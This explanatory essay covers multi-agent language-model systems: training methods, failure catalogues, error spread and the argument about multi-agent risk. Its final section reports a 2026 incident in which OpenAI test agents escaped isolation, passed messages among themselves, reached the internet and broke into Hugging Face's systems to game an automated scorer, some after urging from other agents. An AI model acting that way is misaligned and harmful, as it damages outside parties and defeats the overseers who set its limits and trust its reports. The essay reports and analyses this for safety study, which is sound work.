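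Theorists have proved some guarantees for idealised systems. *From Words to Actions* (2024) studies a planner that uses a language model to direct several actors. It bounds the planner's regret, which is the total amount by which its value falls short of the optimum over repeated attempts. The planner consults the model about each actor in turn and sometimes follows an exploration policy instead. The bound holds only in what the paper calls a "perfect setting". The planner works from one common history, so it avoids the main difficulty of a Dec-POMDP.

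### What training guarantees

Several research groups use MARL to train language-model agents as a team. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies MAGRPO, a 2025 method, as the earliest systematic version of this approach among the work it covers. MAGRPO has the team attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average across those attempts.

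Suppose that a planning agent and a coding agent attempt a task four times and earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The average is 0.5, so training makes the responses in the last attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.5, and those in the first less likely, with a weight of 0.3. Both agents receive the same adjustment, so if the coder succeeded in the last attempt despite a bad plan, training reinforces the bad plan too. Bad plans lower the average reward over many attempts, so the mistake tends to correct itself, but this takes more data. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that this problem, called credit assignment, gets worse when the reward depends on a long exchange between agents.

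Elsewhere in MARL, researchers often use a central critic, a network that sees every agent's information during training and estimates the value of the team's situation. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) avoids one because it takes a lot of compute and is unstable for models of this size. The paper also gives each agent a menu of multi-step options instead of single actions, so the choices can be listed again, but the best policy limited to the menu may be worse than the best policy overall.

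The training also does not change how the team is organised. According to *History Matters* (2026), MAGRPO and a similar method called CoLLM improve what the agents write within a fixed protocol, which sets in advance who takes part and how their outputs fit together. The training therefore does not search for a better way to divide the work.

None of these methods comes with a bound on the optimality gap. The survey of orchestration traces describes a study in which the usual single-agent training method was unstable with several agents. Adjusting each agent's rewards separately restored convergence in that study, but training that converges may still settle on a local optimum, like the two linear pairs of rules in Witsenhausen's problem.

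### How do these teams fail?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed catalogue of failures. It draws on 1,642 records of seven open-source systems working on coding, mathematics and general-purpose agent tasks. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or models of a similar age, so these rates don't show how often current systems fail.

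Six experts read about 150 of the records and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled 15 records independently, refining the definitions between rounds, until they reached an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model labelled the full collection, with an agreement score of 0.77 against the experts. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reproduces most of the breakdown:

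| Category | Share of failures | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a completed step (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking it incorrectly (9.1%) |

Few of these failures are specific to teams. A single agent can also repeat a step or act against its own reasoning, although the catalogue lists acting against one's reasoning as misalignment between agents. The clearest communication failures are withholding information (0.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), which together make up less than a tenth of the total. In one case, an agent that controlled a phone did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor did not ask, and the team repeatedly failed to log in.

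Other failures are simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that did unusually badly with one small model, and found that 22% to 57% of its errors, depending on the dataset, occurred because an agent did not write its answer in the required format.

Changing how agents are organised can help even without a better model. In a simulated software company, one agent could end a discussion before its superior had agreed. Giving the superior the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in the success rate. This evidence concerns design and coordination in general. It does not measure how closely the agents approximate an optimal joint policy, because nobody has computed one for these tasks.

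A newer catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The habits it lists may also be common in discussions that reach the right answer, so the catalogue can help engineers recognise a failure but cannot show how much each habit raises the risk of one.

Agents can also fail because they have learned different conventions, the kind of mismatch that cross-play reveals. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on a rule of pulling over to the left, which they attribute to India. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

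### Does adding agents help?

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and reviews it. Members of decentralised teams debate each other, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The study covered 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of reasoning steps.

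| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did well in financial analysis because separate agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks had to be done step by step. One of them took a single agent three steps, but a team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

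In a Dec-POMDP, adding an agent cannot lower the optimal value if the new agent can stay idle without interfering with the others. A team that does much worse than one agent is therefore normally far from its own optimum. Here, however, each team member had fewer steps than the single agent, so some of the loss may come from that limit rather than from poor decisions.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often (63.0/53.4). After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figures had no statistically significant relationship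 with performance.

A second pattern held up better. Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The language models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so if the pattern still holds, today's stronger models would gain less from added agents on the same tasks. The statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) objects that the statistical model also does not separate the size of a task from the structure of the team.

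### How errors spread

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* explains why dividing a job does not by itself protect a team from mistakes. If ten agents each do a different part, and each is independently right 95% of the time, all ten parts are right in only about 60% of runs. A single agent that did all ten parts equally well would have the same odds. Extra agents catch errors only if some of them repeat or check the others' work.

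Checking can fail too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim spreading through a team as if it were an infection. Errors spread faster when all messages passed through a central agent, at a fitted rate of 0.67 compared with 0.37 in a decentralised team. By the end, the error had reached all of the centralised team and 98% of the decentralised one.

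This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that centralised teams contained errors best. A likely explanation is that a central agent stops the errors it recognises but passes the ones it misses to everybody, so its value depends on how well it checks. If all the agents run the same model, the others may miss the same errors, as in the earlier example of correlated errors. These experiments measure how errors spread and do not compare any team with an optimal one.

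### The argument about catastrophic risk

Hammond and colleagues argue that large numbers of advanced AI agents will soon interact, and that this creates risks that would remain even if each agent were safe on its own. Agents that faithfully serve people with opposing interests may still end up in conflict. Errors that are tolerable in one agent may compound in a network. A group may also acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members has. They add that developers mostly test today's systems in isolation, so the tests could miss these risks.

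They distinguish three kinds of failure by what the agents want and what people want from them. The optimality gap means something different in each:

| Failure | Situation | What the gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents share a goal but fail to act together | The size of the failure |
| Conflict | Agents have different goals and all end up worse off than they could be | Nothing, since no single optimum exists |
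| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | How well they collude, if measured by their own joint reward |

Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as falling short of the optimum, which is the same as the optimality gap. They expect it to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce its plan and the others can adapt to it, because none of them has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues think dangers will remain where agents must decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources. Conflict and collusion, by contrast, might get worse as agents become more capable.

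The argument therefore does not depend mainly on agents being poor optimisers. Hammond and colleagues also do not offer it as proof that a catastrophe is likely. They cite other researchers' catastrophe scenarios but aim for concrete, smaller-scale examples. They acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness, and they leave out the problem of making a single agent pursue the right goal.

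One reply, suggested by that omission, is that the most dangerous multi-agent failures may start with agents that would misbehave alone. If so, training each agent better would remove much of the risk. Another reply is that developers can choose the task and the structure of the team, and Kim and colleagues found that the effect of adding agents depended on both. Neither reply covers agents that meet without anyone planning it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

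### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some found a way to leave messages for others, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

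OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the records: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model.

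The agents appear to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to deceive the automated scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

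The agents may have optimised the right objective badly, or they may have pursued the wrong one. Some of their behaviour looks like poor optimisation. They interfered with one another's work and misunderstood the scorer, trying to evade a check it did not make. Most already had answers that would have passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

A wrong objective explains more. If the agents had understood the scorer perfectly, they could have submitted the answers they had obtained by cheating without attacking Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated. Many agents also recognised that they were acting outside their task, so ignorance of the rules does not explain their behaviour. OpenAI found that the incident came mainly from agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some agents tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. More optimisation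 made the outcome worse, as in the earlier cases where the reward omits the disaster.

An impossible task can encourage agents to cheat. If passing earns 1 point and both failing and giving up earn nothing, cheating that works once in a thousand attempts is worth 0.001 points on average, which is more than stopping earns. If stopping safely earned 0.2 points, cheating would be worthwhile only if it worked more than 20% of the time. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping.

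The score does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks in order to help the group, which an agent that cared only about its own result would have little reason to do. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four causes, along with cheating for reward, persisting on seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without authorisation. In one exchange, an agent hesitated over an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Other agents refused to take part.

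The incident supports Hammond and colleagues on one point, since Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that similarly capable agents would probably not have reached alone. The incident also supports the reply that the problem starts with individual agents, because OpenAI found increasingly complex cheating during the research model's training. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and regarded it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

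These agents had separate tasks and scores, and their designers had not planned for them to communicate, so they were not a team in the Dec-POMDP sense. An optimality gap computed for an isolated agent would not have covered what they did together.

The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They found that those agents made errors, and they could not rule out deception, since the model doing the analysis had also taken part in the attack. Their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, writing for herself, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

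OpenAI points to safeguards it had not applied to these tests. When it later repeated the tasks with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI produced both results itself after the event, when it already knew what to look for.
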